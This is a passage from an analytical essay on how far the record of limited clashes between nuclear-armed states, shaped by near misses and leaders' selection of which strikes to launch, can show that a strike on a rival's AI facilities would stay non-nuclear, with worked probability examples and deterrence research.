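The third episode comes from the war in Ukraine. In September 2022 Ukrainian troops broke through the Russian front in the north-east and were advancing towards Kherson in the south. President Putin announced a mobilisation, threatened to use every means available and said he wasn't bluffing. On 6 October President Biden said that the risk of "Armageddon" was the highest since the Cuban Missile Crisis. American officials still said publicly that they saw no sign that Russia was preparing to use nuclear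 weapons imminently.

That November, American newspapers reported that Russian commanders had discussed when and how they might use a tactical nuclear weapon, apparently without Putin taking part. In 2024, journalists reported that American intelligence had put the chance of nuclear use at 50 per cent or more if the Russian lines in the south collapsed.

A January 2026 paper from the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace supports the alarm about these weeks, and its support is more credible because it dismisses nearly all the other Russian nuclear threats. Voice of America, the US government broadcaster, counted 135 such threats between February 2022 and December 2024. The paper describes most of them as frightening allusions, or gestures that came with no change in the readiness of Russia's nuclear forces. In late September and early October 2022, however, public and secret evidence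 indicated that Russian commanders were "setting the stage" for a possible tactical nuclear attack on the advancing Ukrainians.

Leaders can prepare for a nuclear strike without having decided to launch one. The same paper describes how the Soviet Union raised the alert level of its missile forces in the Far East during the border fighting with China in March 1969. That September, a Soviet writer with KGB connections hinted in a London newspaper at a nuclear attack on China. Michael Gerson, who studied the crisis in detail, found no evidence that Moscow had seriously considered a nuclear strike, and thought it had wanted to push Beijing into negotiating. Russian commanders in 2022 may similarly have wanted Washington to see their preparations. Historians had decades to study what the Soviet leaders intended in 1969, but nobody has comparable access to the Russian leaders of 2022.

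It is also unclear why the danger passed. American officials warned Moscow directly, and China and India signalled that they opposed nuclear use, which were deliberate efforts at control. But in November the Russian army withdrew most of its troops from Kherson across the river Dnipro in good order, so the collapse that worried American intelligence never came. If Ukraine had trapped those troops before they crossed, the warnings would have faced a much harder test. The outcome was not pure luck, but the retreat may explain more of it than the warnings do.

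### Failures narrowly avoided, or safeguards that worked

People who agree on the facts of these episodes still disagree about what near misses prove. Sagan and Pelopidas see them as narrowly avoided failures, while their critics argue that the safeguards worked, because Savitsky didn't fire and the interceptors at Volk Field stayed on the ground.

Both readings are partly right. Suppose dangerous episodes occur at a rate of $\lambda$ a year and each has a probability $s$ of ending in nuclear use. The yearly risk is then roughly $\lambda s$, as long as it is small. When historians discover a previously unknown near miss, they learn that $\lambda$ was higher than they had thought. But they also learn that one more episode ended harmlessly, which is some evidence that $s$ is low. People who emphasize narrow escapes focus mainly on $\lambda$, while those who emphasize safeguards focus mainly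 on $s$.

The choice between them depends on the kind of barrier that held. If engineers or commanders designed it for the purpose, it will probably be there next time, and its success is a reason to trust it. But a jammed searchlight won't be there next time, so its success is no evidence about $s$ in the next crisis, and the episode provides only the bad news about $\lambda$.

Designed barriers also have to be independent, in the sense that whatever breaks one doesn't break the others. Suppose a launch has to get past three barriers, and each fails one time in ten. If they are independent, all three fail together one time in a thousand. Now add a 5 per cent chance of some condition that disables all three at once. The chance that all of them fail becomes

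$$0.05 + 0.95 \times 0.001 \approx 0.051,$$

which is about fifty times higher. An inspector who tested each barrier separately might never notice.

The barriers to a launch on B-59 were not very independent of each other. The Soviet navy expected a captain to get permission from Moscow, and the Americans had a procedure for signalling to submarines, but losing contact with the outside world undermined both. The other officers could object to a launch, at least partly by design, but they were under the same heat and explosions as the captain and had no better idea whether war had started. Arkhipov's presence was the most useful barrier and the least planned, since not every submarine in the group carried an officer of his position.

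The facts needed for this kind of judgement can be hard to get. In September 2026, for example, CNN's *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report* (Lillis and Cohen, 2026) reported that the US military had prepared that spring to intercept a Chinese ship in the Middle East because an intelligence report said it was carrying parts for a nuclear weapons programme. According to The Indian Express' *How an AI chatbot’s false nuclear warning almost triggered US-China war*, which retells CNN's story, an analyst had used a chatbot that misidentified the cargo, and aircraft were already in the air when officials rechecked the intelligence.

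Four unnamed people gave CNN the story, and the Pentagon didn't respond to its questions. Later accounts add no new evidence. Biddle (2026), in *AI Almost Started a U.S.–China War*, relies on CNN. FedScoop's *Trump’s AI use to inform military operations questioned by House duo* covers a letter in which two members of Congress mention the episode. Three senators have asked for an investigation, but Gulf News' *3 US Senators seek probe of US military AI failures* points out that the material the senators released doesn't independently establish what happened. Even if every detail is true, boarding a ship is several steps away from nuclear use, and Biddle skips those steps when he says that the incident could have led to human extinction. The reports also don't explain why the officials looked again. The second look would show that a safeguard worked if a rule required it, but it was luck if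 somebody just had a bad feeling about the report. Until an investigator finds out, the episode is too uncertain to support either side.

### How people react to a near miss

Governments may draw the wrong lesson from a near miss even when they know all about it. In *How Near-Misses Influence Decision Making Under Risk* (2008), Robin Dillon and Catherine Tinsley tested how people respond to near misses. Their participants included students and people who worked for NASA or its contractors.

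In one experiment, participants judged a fictional manager, Chris, who had skipped an investigation of a possible design flaw before launching an unmanned spacecraft. Some read that the mission went perfectly. Others read that the flaw caused a problem, but the craft could still send back its data because the sun happened to be in the right position. A third group read that the sun was in the wrong position and the craft was lost. Chris made the same decisions in all three stories, and only the position of the sun separated the near miss from the failure. Participants still rated him about as well after the near miss as after the success, and worse after the failure.

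Participants in another experiment had to decide whether a rover on Mars should drive on or wait. They learned that a severe storm was 95 per cent likely, and that driving through one carried a 40 per cent chance of destroying the rover's wheels. Half of them also learned that the rover had come through earlier storms undamaged. About 75 per cent of that group chose to drive, compared with 13 per cent of those who knew nothing about earlier storms.

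This isn't obviously irrational. At a 40 per cent risk per storm, a rover would survive three storms only about 22 per cent of the time ($0.6^3 \approx 0.22$), so three survivals are a fair reason to suspect that the true risk is lower. But the participants don't seem to have reasoned this way. When Dillon and Tinsley asked them, both groups still put the risk at 40 per cent, but the people who knew about the earlier storms had become more comfortable with it.

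Tinsley, Dillon and Matthew Cronin followed this up in 2012 with studies of hurricanes and oil drilling, and found that the description of a near miss affects how people respond to it. People took more risk afterwards if they saw it as a disaster that didn't happen, and more precautions if they saw it as a disaster that almost happened.

A government deciding whether to bomb a nuclear-armed rival has more at stake than a volunteer making decisions about an imaginary rover, and it has staff whose job is to disagree. So the figures of 75 and 13 per cent shouldn't be applied to presidents. The direction of the effect is still worrying, because a list of limited clashes describes each as a disaster that didn't happen. A leader who reads the list might accept a strike without concluding that it was safe.

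### Accidents inside and outside a crisis

Sceptics of the luck argument think that its supporters exaggerate the danger. Bruno Tertrais, a French strategist, reviewed 37 alleged nuclear close calls in *On the Brink—Really?* (2017) and credited their outcomes mostly to leaders' caution and working safeguards. He has a point about the stories, which tend to become more dramatic with retelling, as B-59 shows. People who say they witnessed a near-catastrophe attract attention.

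Other sceptics separate accidents during a crisis from accidents at other times. If a warhead falls off an aircraft in a quiet year, people may die, but governments aren't expecting an attack and so are unlikely to mistake the accident for one. Most recorded nuclear accidents happened outside a crisis, and the sceptics conclude that these carried much less danger of escalation than the long lists of accidents suggest.

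The false alarm of September 1983 partly supports this view. A Soviet early-warning system reported five incoming American missiles. Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty, judged the report false, partly because he didn't believe the United States would start a war with only five. Relations were very bad that autumn, but the two countries weren't fighting, which made the warning easier to disbelieve.

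The sceptics also say that blaming accidents on careless military organisations leaves out the decisions of political leaders. In their account, the most dangerous accidents tend to follow a leader's decision to challenge the status quo. Khrushchev sent missiles to Cuba, and the resulting crisis put Savitsky's submarine underneath American destroyers. The same navy with the same rules would have been far less dangerous in a calm year. The sceptics expect leaders to become less aggressive as they gain experience with nuclear weapons, though India's growing willingness to strike Pakistan is hard to reconcile with this.

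This is a good reply to anyone who measures the risk by adding up every mishap since 1945, but it does much less to support the inference from limited clashes to a strike on AI facilities. All the clashes were crises, so the sceptics' discount doesn't apply to them. It wouldn't apply to the strike either, because bombing a rival's data centres is a severe challenge to the status quo and would create a crisis if there wasn't one already. Leaders who choose to start a crisis can't choose which officers will be on duty during it or what those officers will believe. If an early-warning officer saw five missiles on his screen an hour after American missiles had hit a Chinese data centre, he would have much less reason than Petrov did to think the computer was wrong.

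## The view that states fight only the clashes they expect to contain

Leaders can't control everything that happens in a crisis, but they can choose which crises to start. If they fought only when they expected to contain the fighting, this strategic selection may explain why the clashes stayed limited. In that case, fear of nuclear war had its main effect before the fighting began, by deterring leaders from starting clashes they didn't expect to contain.

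Alexander George and Richard Smoke suggested something close to this in 1974, after studying cases in which American deterrence had failed. Christopher Achen and Duncan Snidal's *Rational Deterrence Theory and Comparative Case Studies* (1989) quotes George and Smoke's proposition that a government almost never challenges deterrence unless it believes it can calculate the risks and avoid the unacceptable ones. The proposition is about the government's belief, which may be wrong.

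### How a crisis filters out the less determined

The political scientist James Fearon (1994), in *Signaling versus the Balance of Power and Interests*, modelled a crisis as four decisions.

1. A challenger decides whether to threaten or to leave things as they are.
2. The defender decides whether to answer with a threat of its own, for example by mobilising troops.
3. The challenger decides whether to act on its threat or back down.
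4. If the challenger acts, the defender decides whether to fight or give way.

Each government knows how bad a war would be for itself but has to guess how bad it would be for the other. People at home may also punish a leader who backs down after a public threat. A government that is bluffing therefore risks more by making a threat than one that means it.

If both governments knew everything about each other, every threat that a defender made at step 2 would fail. The challenger would have foreseen the resistance, so it would have started the crisis only if it was willing to fight anyway. Uncertainty softens this result but doesn't remove it. To see why, reduce the crisis to a single choice. Suppose the challenger gains $g$ if the defender gives way, loses $c$ if there is a war, and thinks the defender will fight with probability $q$. A challenge is worthwhile only if

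$$(1-q)\,g > q\,c, \quad\text{which means}\quad \frac{c}{g} < \frac{1-q}{q}.$$

When $q$ is 0.1, the challenger will go ahead even if the war would be eight times as bad as the prize is good, but when $q$ is 0.9, it will go ahead only if the war would be less than a ninth as bad. So the few governments that challenge a defender with a reputation for toughness are mostly ones that don't much mind fighting, and a threat to fight is unlikely to deter them.

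In Fearon's full model, $q$ depends on how much the defender cares about the issue. The defender loses $a_D$ if it gives way, and its loss from war is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and $k$. It prefers to fight whenever its loss from war would be less than $a_D$, so the challenger's initial estimate of $q$ is $a_D/k$.

*Selection Effects and Deterrence* (Fearon 2002) concludes that threats made during a crisis tend to fail in the cases where they are most credible. This happens because, across many crises, the credible threats are mostly aimed at governments that had already decided to accept a war. In any one crisis, a more credible threat would still work better than a less credible one.

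Fearon finds the pattern in July 1914. Austria-Hungary's leaders expected Serbia to resist their ultimatum. Serbia mobilised almost immediately, an entirely believable sign that it would resist, but the Austrians had already allowed for this. The German chancellor, Bethmann Hollweg, thought Russia was about as likely to fight as not and that Britain would probably stay out. German leaders kept doubting Britain's warnings until it declared war. Yet after the British foreign secretary's warning of 29 July, Bethmann twice cabled Vienna to urge restraint, but the cables came too late to have any effect.

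The contrast with 1903 is sharper. Germany sent gunboats to make Venezuela pay its debts, after American officials had indicated that they wouldn't oppose this if Germany took no territory. The United States then gathered a large fleet in the Caribbean, and Germany accepted arbitration. Historians still argue about whether President Roosevelt had threatened war. A doubtful threat worked in 1903 because Germany, unlike Austria-Hungary in 1914, wasn't seeking a fight.

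This weakens India's claim that its 2019 raid on Balakot called Pakistan's nuclear bluff. India presumably chose the target and weapons with Pakistan's nuclear threat in mind, so the raid shows only that the threat didn't prevent an attack India thought it could get away with. The record wouldn't include any larger attack that the threat did prevent.

### Fearon's test of the model

Fearon tested the model on 58 crises since 1885, which Paul Huth and Bruce Russett had collected. In each, a challenger threatened a smaller state and a defender threatened to protect it. Huth and Russett counted 34 successes for the defenders. Richard Ned Lebow and Janice Gross Stein, who reviewed most of the same crises, thought that only ten qualified as cases of deterrence and that it had worked in at most two. Both pairs attributed the disagreement to how they interpreted the historical evidence. Fearon points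 out that Lebow and Stein had kept the crises in which both sides' threats were credible, which are the ones where his model predicts that deterrent threats will fail.

He also made the more demanding prediction that, once a crisis has begun, threats should fail more often if something such as an alliance had already shown that the defender would probably fight. He compared four kinds of tie between the defender and the state it was protecting.

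| Tie | Correlation with the defender fighting, in the 24 crises where its threat failed | Correlation with the threat succeeding, in all 58 crises |
|---|---|---|
| Alliance | 0.17 | −0.12 |
| Geographical closeness | 0.44 | −0.17 |
| Arms supplies | −0.20 | 0.14 |
| Trade | 0.45 | 0.02 |

The evidence supports Fearon, but only weakly. The signs should be opposite in each row, and they are for everything except trade, but the correlations are small and come from a small set of crises. When Fearon controls for other factors, the results for alliances and arms supplies hold up, the result for closeness is weaker, and the result for trade contradicts the model.

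### Successful deterrence leaves no crisis to study

Political scientists distinguish general deterrence, which stops a state from making a challenge at all, from immediate deterrence, which tries to stop a challenge that has already begun. When general deterrence works, there is no crisis, so historians have no particular reason to write about that period.

Achen and Snidal used this argument to attack a group of books that claimed to refute deterrence theory by examining crises. A crisis is already a failure of general deterrence, so testing the theory this way is rather like judging burglar alarms by interviewing people whose houses have been burgled. Achen and Snidal called the resulting tests "so biased as to be useless", though they thought case studies essential for developing theories.

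Adding the quiet years to the sample doesn't fully solve the problem because, as with the American power grid, it is hard to tell an attack that somebody deterred from one that nobody intended. *Dancing in the Dark* (2023), a study of deterrence research by the Dutch institute HCSS, makes the same point. Achen and Snidal show how much this can matter with a hypothetical example in which sharing a superpower ally seems to make war between two countries 10 per cent less likely, but half the pairs in the sample were never hostile. The whole effect must then come from the hostile half, so the true figure for those pairs is 20 per cent.

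Even well-documented crises can be hard to classify. In 1958 China shelled the Taiwanese-held island of Quemoy, and the United States helped Taiwan hold it. Achen and Snidal note that Russett called the crisis a success for deterrence, George and Smoke called it a failure, and Lebow left it out because he didn't think it was acute enough.

### What statistical corrections can repair

Limiting a claim to the clashes that happened doesn't always avoid this problem, as Signorino (2002) explains in *Strategy and Selection in International Relations*. Researchers who test a drug only on men can still learn its effect on men, without claiming anything about women. But if whatever put a case in the sample also affected its outcome, the conclusions can be wrong even for the cases in the sample.

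The second problem is the one that affects clashes between nuclear-armed states. Imagine four possible attacks, with these chances of nuclear use.

| | Calm rival | Frightened rival |
|---|---|---|
| Light attack | 1% | 10% |
| Heavy attack | 10% | 30% |

On average, a light attack carries a risk of 5.5 per cent and a heavy one 20 per cent, so heavier violence adds 14.5 points. If leaders launch every attack except the heavy one against the frightened rival, the light attacks that happen still average 5.5 per cent, but the heavy one carries only 10 per cent. Heavier violence then seems to add just 4.5 points, although it adds nine even against the calm rival. The heavy attack looks fairly safe because leaders used heavy force only where something else made it safer. The same thing could have happened with India's increasingly severe strikes on Pakistan.

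Statisticians correct for this selection effect by modelling the decision to enter a crisis together with its outcome. In *Conceptual and selection bias issues in deterrence* (2001), Vesna Danilovic assembled a new set of crises from 1895 to 1985 and treated compromise as a third outcome between success and failure. She also tried to account for what the challenger believed before each crisis, which nobody can observe directly.

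Signorino compared corrections on simulated data. Ignoring that each state anticipates the other's reply distorted the results more than ignoring hidden factors that influence both states' decisions. The standard selection models were better only when states knew almost nothing about each other's preferences. Signorino and Tarar (2006) later included states' anticipation of each other's replies in a statistical analysis of deterrence crises.

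These methods work for deterrent threats because some succeeded and others failed. No clash between nuclear-armed states has ended in nuclear use, so there are no uncontained clashes to compare with the contained ones, and no correction can estimate what separates the two. A correction would also need a list of the attacks that leaders rejected, with some measure of how dangerous they were.

### Ten possible strikes

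A simple example shows what such a record can hide. Suppose leaders consider ten strikes on a nuclear-armed rival over several decades. Five of them carry a 1 per cent risk of nuclear use and five carry a 30 per cent risk, and the outcome of one doesn't affect the others. If the leaders launch only the five safe strikes, the chance that none of them leads to nuclear use is

$$0.99^5 \approx 0.95.$$

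The record will probably be clean, but it gives no evidence about the risk of the five strikes that states rejected. The chance of a clean record would have been the same whether those strikes had a 1 per cent risk, like the ones launched, or a 90 per cent risk.

If the leaders also launch one dangerous strike by mistake, the chance of a clean record falls to $0.99^5 \times 0.7 \approx 0.67$, so a clean record is still likely. If we initially thought they were equally likely to have made this mistake or none, a clean record should lower our estimate of the probability that they made it only from 50 per cent to about 41 per cent.

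| Strikes that leaders launch | Chance of a clean record | Average risk of a launched strike |
|---|---|---|
| The five safe ones | 95% | 1% |
| The five safe ones and one dangerous one | 67% | 6% |
| Any five, chosen at random | 42% | 15.5% |
| The five dangerous ones | 17% | 30% |

The rival and its weapons are the same in every row, and only the leaders' choices differ. A clean record is therefore partly evidence about how leaders choose. It counts against the idea that they choose strikes at random, and more strongly against the idea that they prefer dangerous ones, but it can't show that the strikes they avoided would have been safe.

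In practice, the five safe strikes and the five dangerous ones would fall along a range of risk, which leaders would have to estimate. The main result would still hold as long as leaders tended to avoid the riskier strikes.

### When the observed clashes are more dangerous than average

Perfectly calculating leaders could launch only the dangerous strikes if they expected to gain much more from them than from safer ones. Suppose a strike is worth $B$ to the attacker and carries a probability $p$ of nuclear war, in which the attacker would lose $C$. The attacker launches if $B > pC$.

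If $C$ is 100, a strike over a minor quarrel might be worth 0.5 and carry a 1 per cent risk. Its expected cost is 1, so leaders don't strike. A strike over something vital might be worth 40 and carry a 30 per cent risk. Its expected cost is 30, so they go ahead. If every strike were worth 10, the same rule would allow only strikes with a risk below 10 per cent, and the record would show safe clashes. Whether the observed clashes are safer or more dangerous than average depends on how closely the value of a strike is tied to its danger, and we can't learn that from the clashes alone.

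If the clashes that happened were unusually dangerous, the record would make the average possible clash look riskier than it is, especially to someone counting near misses. The absence of nuclear use would then be more reassuring, because less dangerous clashes would probably not have gone nuclear either.

Fearon's crises contain evidence for both possibilities. After 1945, deterrent threats worked in 12 of the 15 crises in which the defender had nuclear weapons and in only two of the nine in which it didn't. Fearon doubts that this is because the challengers feared a nuclear attack, since a nuclear threat could have made the difference in at most two of the 15. He thinks states rarely challenged a nuclear power over anything it clearly cared about. The nuclear defender bordered the state it was protecting in only one of the 15 crises, while the non-nuclear defender did in five of the nine.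 If governments chose the clashes between nuclear-armed states in this way, they were fighting over things that were less important to their rivals, and the record would be too optimistic a guide to an attack on something a rival thinks vital.

Only one of those 15 crises had a nuclear-armed challenger as well as a nuclear-armed defender. In 1979 China attacked Vietnam despite a threat from the Soviet Union, which was supporting Vietnam. The two nuclear powers avoided fighting each other because the Soviet Union gave way and kept its army out of the war, but an attacker can't count on a defender doing that.

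The evidence that some states are unusually determined comes from pairs that had already faced each other in a crisis. Deterrent threats failed in 22 of the 40 crises between such pairs, but in only two of the 18 in which the challenger and defender had not faced each other before. (Fearon prints 18 failures out of 40, but there were 24 failures in all, so the number must be 22.) Fearon infers that an earlier crisis identifies a pair of states with at least one issue over which both are unusually willing to fight, whichever of them backed down.

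India and Pakistan fit that description, and they account for three of the five clashes on the usual list. Their ability to keep fighting limited despite caring so much about Kashmir may suggest that less hostile states could too, but only if determination makes a state more willing both to fight for territory and to use nuclear weapons for it. Fearon's model doesn't establish this, because it explains why the states in a crisis are determined, not how likely a war between them is to become nuclear.

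A strike on AI facilities seems more likely to resemble the vital case, with a high $B$ and a high $p$. An attacker who follows MAIM's reasoning would fear for its survival, and so would accept risks that India would not have accepted in 2019. The rival may also not see itself as the challenger. HCSS notes that who is deterring whom depends on the observer. An American government might see a Chinese AI project as the original challenge and its own strike as a response, while Beijing would see the strike as the challenge and feel it had to respond.

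### Why fear of accidents prevents most fighting

Selection can shape the record in this way only if leaders avoid fights because of the nuclear risk. Neither side should expect a deliberate nuclear attack in a quarrel over a border, because launching one against a state that can retaliate would be close to suicide. Schram (2025), in *Conflicts that Leave Something to Chance*, argues that the danger lies instead in unintended escalation. A radar operator may misread a signal, a local commander may exceed his orders, or an attack on communications may make a government think it is about to lose its nuclear weapons.

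In Schram's model, a defender first chooses how heavily to arm. The challenger then decides whether to challenge, and the defender decides whether to give way or fight. Once fighting begins, neither side makes further decisions. Every moment carries some chance that the war will end conventionally and some chance that it will end in a nuclear exchange. If the defender's chance of winning a conventional war is $p_D$, the probability that the war turns nuclear is

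$$\frac{n}{n + \dfrac{\alpha}{p_D(1-p_D)}},$$

where $n$ is the rate at which nuclear accidents arise and $\alpha$ sets how quickly wars end conventionally. The expression $p_D(1-p_D)$ is largest when the two sides are evenly matched, so even fights last longest and allow the most time for something to go wrong. With $\alpha = 1$ and $n = 0.4$, an even fight turns nuclear about 9 per cent of the time. If one side has a 95 per cent chance of winning, the figure is about 2 per cent.

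Schram concludes that nuclear weapons make fighting rarer but can make it more aggressive, because leaders want to finish quickly. He gives the Soviet suppression of the Hungarian uprising in 1956 and India's conduct in Kashmir in 2019 as examples. If he is right, the fights missing from the record are disproportionately long and evenly matched. The four-day conflict between India and Pakistan in May 2025 fits this pattern reasonably well, but the Kargil war, which lasted for weeks, does not.

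This favours a bounded strike, which is meant to be over in a night, only if the fighting stops when the strike does. The attacker controls only how long its own attack lasts. The United States and China are much more evenly matched than the Soviet Union and the Hungarian rebels were, so if China fought back, the war could be a long one. In the model, a sudden and severe first blow also carries no extra danger of its own. The possibility that it does, which Schram leaves to future research, is probably the most important one for a strike on a data centre.

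In the model, the risk of an accident makes war worse for both the challenger and the defender, and a defender that fears an accident enough may give way. A challenger that expects this has more reason to attack. So fear of accidents can prevent most fighting and still encourage some of it. A state could strike a rival's AI facilities in the hope that the rival would be too frightened to reply.

### Leaders who judge the risk badly

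So far we have assumed that leaders know roughly how dangerous each strike is, but many scholars doubt that real leaders do. Lebow argues that leaders in deterrence theory look for opportunities, whereas many of those who start conflicts act out of need. They face trouble at home or a worsening position abroad, and they may use force even when the military balance is against them. Need can also affect their judgement, since a leader who feels he has to attack has a motive to believe that the attack will go well.

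Leaders also have to make this choice when they know least. Beardsley and Wilkenfeld (2024) say there is some evidence that crises are most volatile in their early stages, when neither side clearly understands the other's red lines or how the other will perceive its actions. A surprise strike on a data centre would come at the start of a crisis, before the attacker had learned anything from the rival's behaviour.

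Research into who wins wars offers some evidence on the other side. Dan Reiter argues that democracies are better than autocracies at identifying wars they can win, and so win more of the wars they start. Critics have offered cases they think contradict this, and he has defended the theory against several of them. But even if he is right, that skill may not extend to judging the risk of nuclear war. Leaders can learn to choose winnable wars because those who choose badly lose. A leader who takes a 30 per cent risk of nuclear war, believing it is 1 per cent, will discover his mistake only if the war happens. If it doesn't, his colleagues and successors will probably think he judged the risk well.

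If leaders can't tell safe strikes from dangerous ones, selection is weaker and the past clashes are more like a random sample. A clean record then tells us more about strikes in general than it would if leaders had carefully picked the safe ones. In the ten-strike example, five strikes chosen at random would leave a clean record only 42 per cent of the time, so a clean record is some reason to think the strikes were safer than we had supposed. But we also have less reason to trust the next leader's choice. A critic who dismisses the record because leaders picked only safe strikes can't also say that leaders had no idea which strikes were safe.

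Leaders can presumably judge the risk of escalation in some cases but not in others. They can surely tell that bombing a rival's missile silos is more dangerous than bombing a camp on a hillside. It is much less clear that they could tell which of two attacks on data centres is more dangerous, since no government has any experience of how a nuclear-armed state responds to one.

### Forecasts and advice

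Most people who walk out on a frozen lake get home safely, partly because they check the ice first. If you see a stranger on the ice, you can reasonably predict that he will be fine, but this doesn't mean that you can safely walk on ice you haven't checked, let alone ice that the locals avoid.

The record of limited clashes can likewise be more useful for forecasting than for advice. Suppose an ally learns that a cautious government has just launched a small strike on a nuclear-armed rival, and wants to know what will probably happen next. The government's decision is evidence, because such governments tend to reject the strikes that look worst. If leaders choose as they do in the first row of the ten-strike table, the risk is 1 per cent. Even if they make the one mistake in the second row, the average risk is about 6 per cent.

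An adviser who has to say whether to launch a particular strike, by contrast, needs to know the risk of that strike. He can't tell from the limited outcomes of other governments' chosen strikes whether this one is the kind they chose or the kind they rejected. If his leader has so far held back because the strike looks dangerous, it probably belongs with the rejected ones, which carry a 30 per cent risk in the example. It would be a mistake to use the record of limited clashes to talk the leader out of his caution, since that sort of caution may have kept more dangerous strikes out of the record.

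Even the forecast that a clash would stay limited is less secure for a strike on AI facilities, because the rival's progress would largely determine when the attacker struck. A government firmly committed to sabotaging any bid for AI dominance would have even less choice about timing. To deter its rival, it would have promised to act when the rival crossed a line, whatever the risk of escalation at the time.

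The adviser could strengthen his case by finding out what earlier leaders had checked before they attacked and showing that this strike passes the same checks. They may have asked, for example, whether the target mattered to the rival's survival, or whether the rival could stop fighting without humiliation. But his case would then depend on the answers for this data centre, and the number of past clashes that stayed limited would add little.

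## How much a few clashes without nuclear use can prove

Only five clashes are available to judge from, and none of them turned nuclear. That would be a small sample even if leaders had never picked their clashes and each one were a fair test of how easily fighting between nuclear-armed states turns nuclear. Doctors face a similar problem when a new drug has harmed none of its first few patients, and the same arithmetic applies here.

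### The upper bound and the best guess

Call the risk of nuclear use in each clash $p$ and the number of clashes $n$. If $p$ is the same every time and the clashes don't affect each other, the chance of getting through all of them without nuclear use is $(1-p)^n$. Statisticians often set an upper bound on $p$ by finding the value at which such a clean record would have been only 5 per cent likely:

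$$(1-p)^n = 0.05, \quad\text{which means}\quad p = 1 - 0.05^{1/n}.$$

With five clashes the bound is 45 per cent, which means that five outcomes without nuclear use are strong evidence only against risks above 45 per cent per clash. Hardly anyone believes the true risk is that high. We can fairly dismiss a claim that each clash had a 50 per cent chance of going nuclear, because all five would then have stayed non-nuclear only about 3 per cent of the time. But the record doesn't refute a claim of 13 per cent, since at that risk five clashes in a row stay non-nuclear about half the time.

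| Clashes without nuclear use | 95% upper bound on the risk per clash | Laplace's rule |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 45% | 14.3% |
| 10 | 26% | 8.3% |
| 20 | 14% | 4.5% |
| 299 | 1% | 0.3% |

About 299 clashes without nuclear use would bring the 95 per cent upper bound on the chance of nuclear use per clash below 1 per cent. Five such clashes occurred from 1969 to 2025, and at that rate reaching 299 would take another 3,000 years or more.

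The last column is a best guess rather than a bound. It uses the French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace's formula for the chance that the next trial fails after $n$ successes and no failures. He initially treated every risk between 0 and 100 per cent as equally likely, then gave the higher risks less weight in light of the successes. The weighted average of the risks is $1/(n+2)$.

Both methods assume that the clashes are independent and equally risky. They also assume that we would still be here to count a failure, which is a separate problem. Laplace's rule also needs a starting belief, and it uses a strange one for this case: a 50 per cent risk of nuclear use in the very first clash. Someone else might start at 1 per cent, held as firmly as if they had seen one nuclear war in a hundred earlier clashes. After the same five clashes without nuclear use, their estimate would fall only to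 0.95 per cent. Nearly all of the gap between that estimate and Laplace's therefore comes from the different starting beliefs.

### A robust world and a fragile one

It may be more natural to compare two definite possibilities. In a robust world, each clash carries a 0.1 per cent risk of nuclear use. In a fragile world, each carries a 10 per cent risk. Suppose we begin by thinking the two equally likely. Five clean clashes have a 99.5 per cent chance of happening in the robust world and a 59 per cent chance in the fragile one, so the probability that we live in the robust world becomes

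$$\frac{0.999^5}{0.999^5 + 0.9^5} \approx \frac{0.995}{0.995 + 0.590} \approx 0.63.$$

The risk in the next clash is then $0.63 \times 0.1\% + 0.37 \times 10\%$, or about 3.8 per cent, down from about 5 per cent before any clashes. The drop is small because even in a fragile world, five clashes would usually pass without nuclear use.

After five clashes without nuclear use, somebody who was 90 per cent sure of the robust world would be 94 per cent sure, and somebody who gave it a 10 per cent chance would give it 16 per cent. People who trust the record and people who put it down to luck can therefore both keep nearly the same beliefs as before, without either side making a mistake. Somebody starting from even odds would need to see 29 such clashes to be 95 per cent sure of the robust world.

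### Which clashes to count

The count of five clashes depends on the rule used to choose them. *Risking Nuclear Escalation*, a monograph from the Association of the United States Army (AUSA), counts only two direct conflicts between nuclear powers, those of 1969 and 1999.

*Historical Case Study*, by the political scientist Andrew Bennett, offers a wider list of twelve well-documented episodes in which leaders contemplated using nuclear weapons. Bennett defines this broadly, counting any leader who advocated nuclear use at a high-level meeting, ordered a study of it during a crisis, or put nuclear forces on higher alert. In most of the twelve, the opponent had no nuclear weapons, as in Korea and Vietnam. Only four set two nuclear-armed states against each other, and three of those (Berlin in 1961, Cuba in 1962 and the Middle East in 1973) involved little or no fighting between them. The fourth,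 the Soviet–Chinese fighting of 1969, is already on the usual list.

An even wider count comes from the political scientist Matthew Kroenig, who studied whether the state with more nuclear weapons tends to win a crisis. *Survivability not superiority*, a critical reanalysis of his work, describes his data as 26 disputes between 1946 and 2001.

| What counts | Cases | 95% upper bound on the risk per case |
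|---|---|---|
| Fighting with at least 1,000 battle deaths | 1 (Kargil) | 95% |
| Air or missile strikes on the rival's undisputed territory | 2 (2019 and 2025) | 78% |
| The usual list of limited clashes | 5 | 45% |
| The usual list plus Berlin, Cuba and the Middle East | 8 | 31% |
| Kroenig's disputes between nuclear-armed states | 26 | 11% |

The bound falls as the rule gets looser, but the added cases are less and less like a missile strike on a data centre. The closest match is the second row, which contains two cases, both between India and Pakistan. The count is also easy to inflate by accident. A dataset that records each of Kroenig's disputes once from each side's point of view has 52 rows, and counting each row as a separate case would give a bound of about 6 per cent, even though the dataset adds no disputes.

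Researchers with larger datasets face the same difficulty. The standard collection of military disputes between states includes many trivial incidents, so many researchers keep only the disputes in which at least one soldier died. The University of Alabama's *Do Not Select on Fatal Conflicts!* warns that this rule excludes the Cuban Missile Crisis, the Berlin blockade and more than 200 other named confrontations. The rule still keeps a 1965 incident in which two Turkish soldiers died after a flock of sheep strayed towards Syria.

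The Cuban example is less certain than it appears in the warning. A Soviet crew shot down an American aircraft over Cuba and killed its pilot, Rudolf Anderson, so a coder could reasonably record one death and include the crisis. But it would be odd for the most dangerous crisis of the Cold War to count as evidence only because one pilot was killed.

More than a tenth of the disputes in the standard collection have no figure for deaths. The Alabama researchers looked these up and found that eleven had more than 999 battle deaths. Gibler, Miller and Little, in *An Analysis of the Militarized Interstate Dispute (MID) Dataset, 1816-2001*, also recommended dropping 251 cases because they could find no military incident or because the dispute was already listed under another entry. Errors on this scale may cancel out in a study of thousands of disputes, but a single error can matter a great deal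 when there are only five cases.

Proxy wars are another gap in the evidence. *Shadow Wars in the Shadow of the Bomb* (2026) attributes the mixed results of earlier research to its neglect of indirect conflicts. Counting them would add many Cold War cases without nuclear use, but in most of those the nuclear-armed states took care not to shoot at each other.

### Clashes that depend on one another

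The upper bound is calculated as if the five clashes were independent, but three of them were between India and Pakistan. Each time, the two countries were quarrelling over the same territory and the United States was trying to restrain both. If the same thing kept all three clashes limited, they are closer to one test than to three. Counting them as one reduces the number of clashes from five to three and raises the upper bound to 63 per cent.

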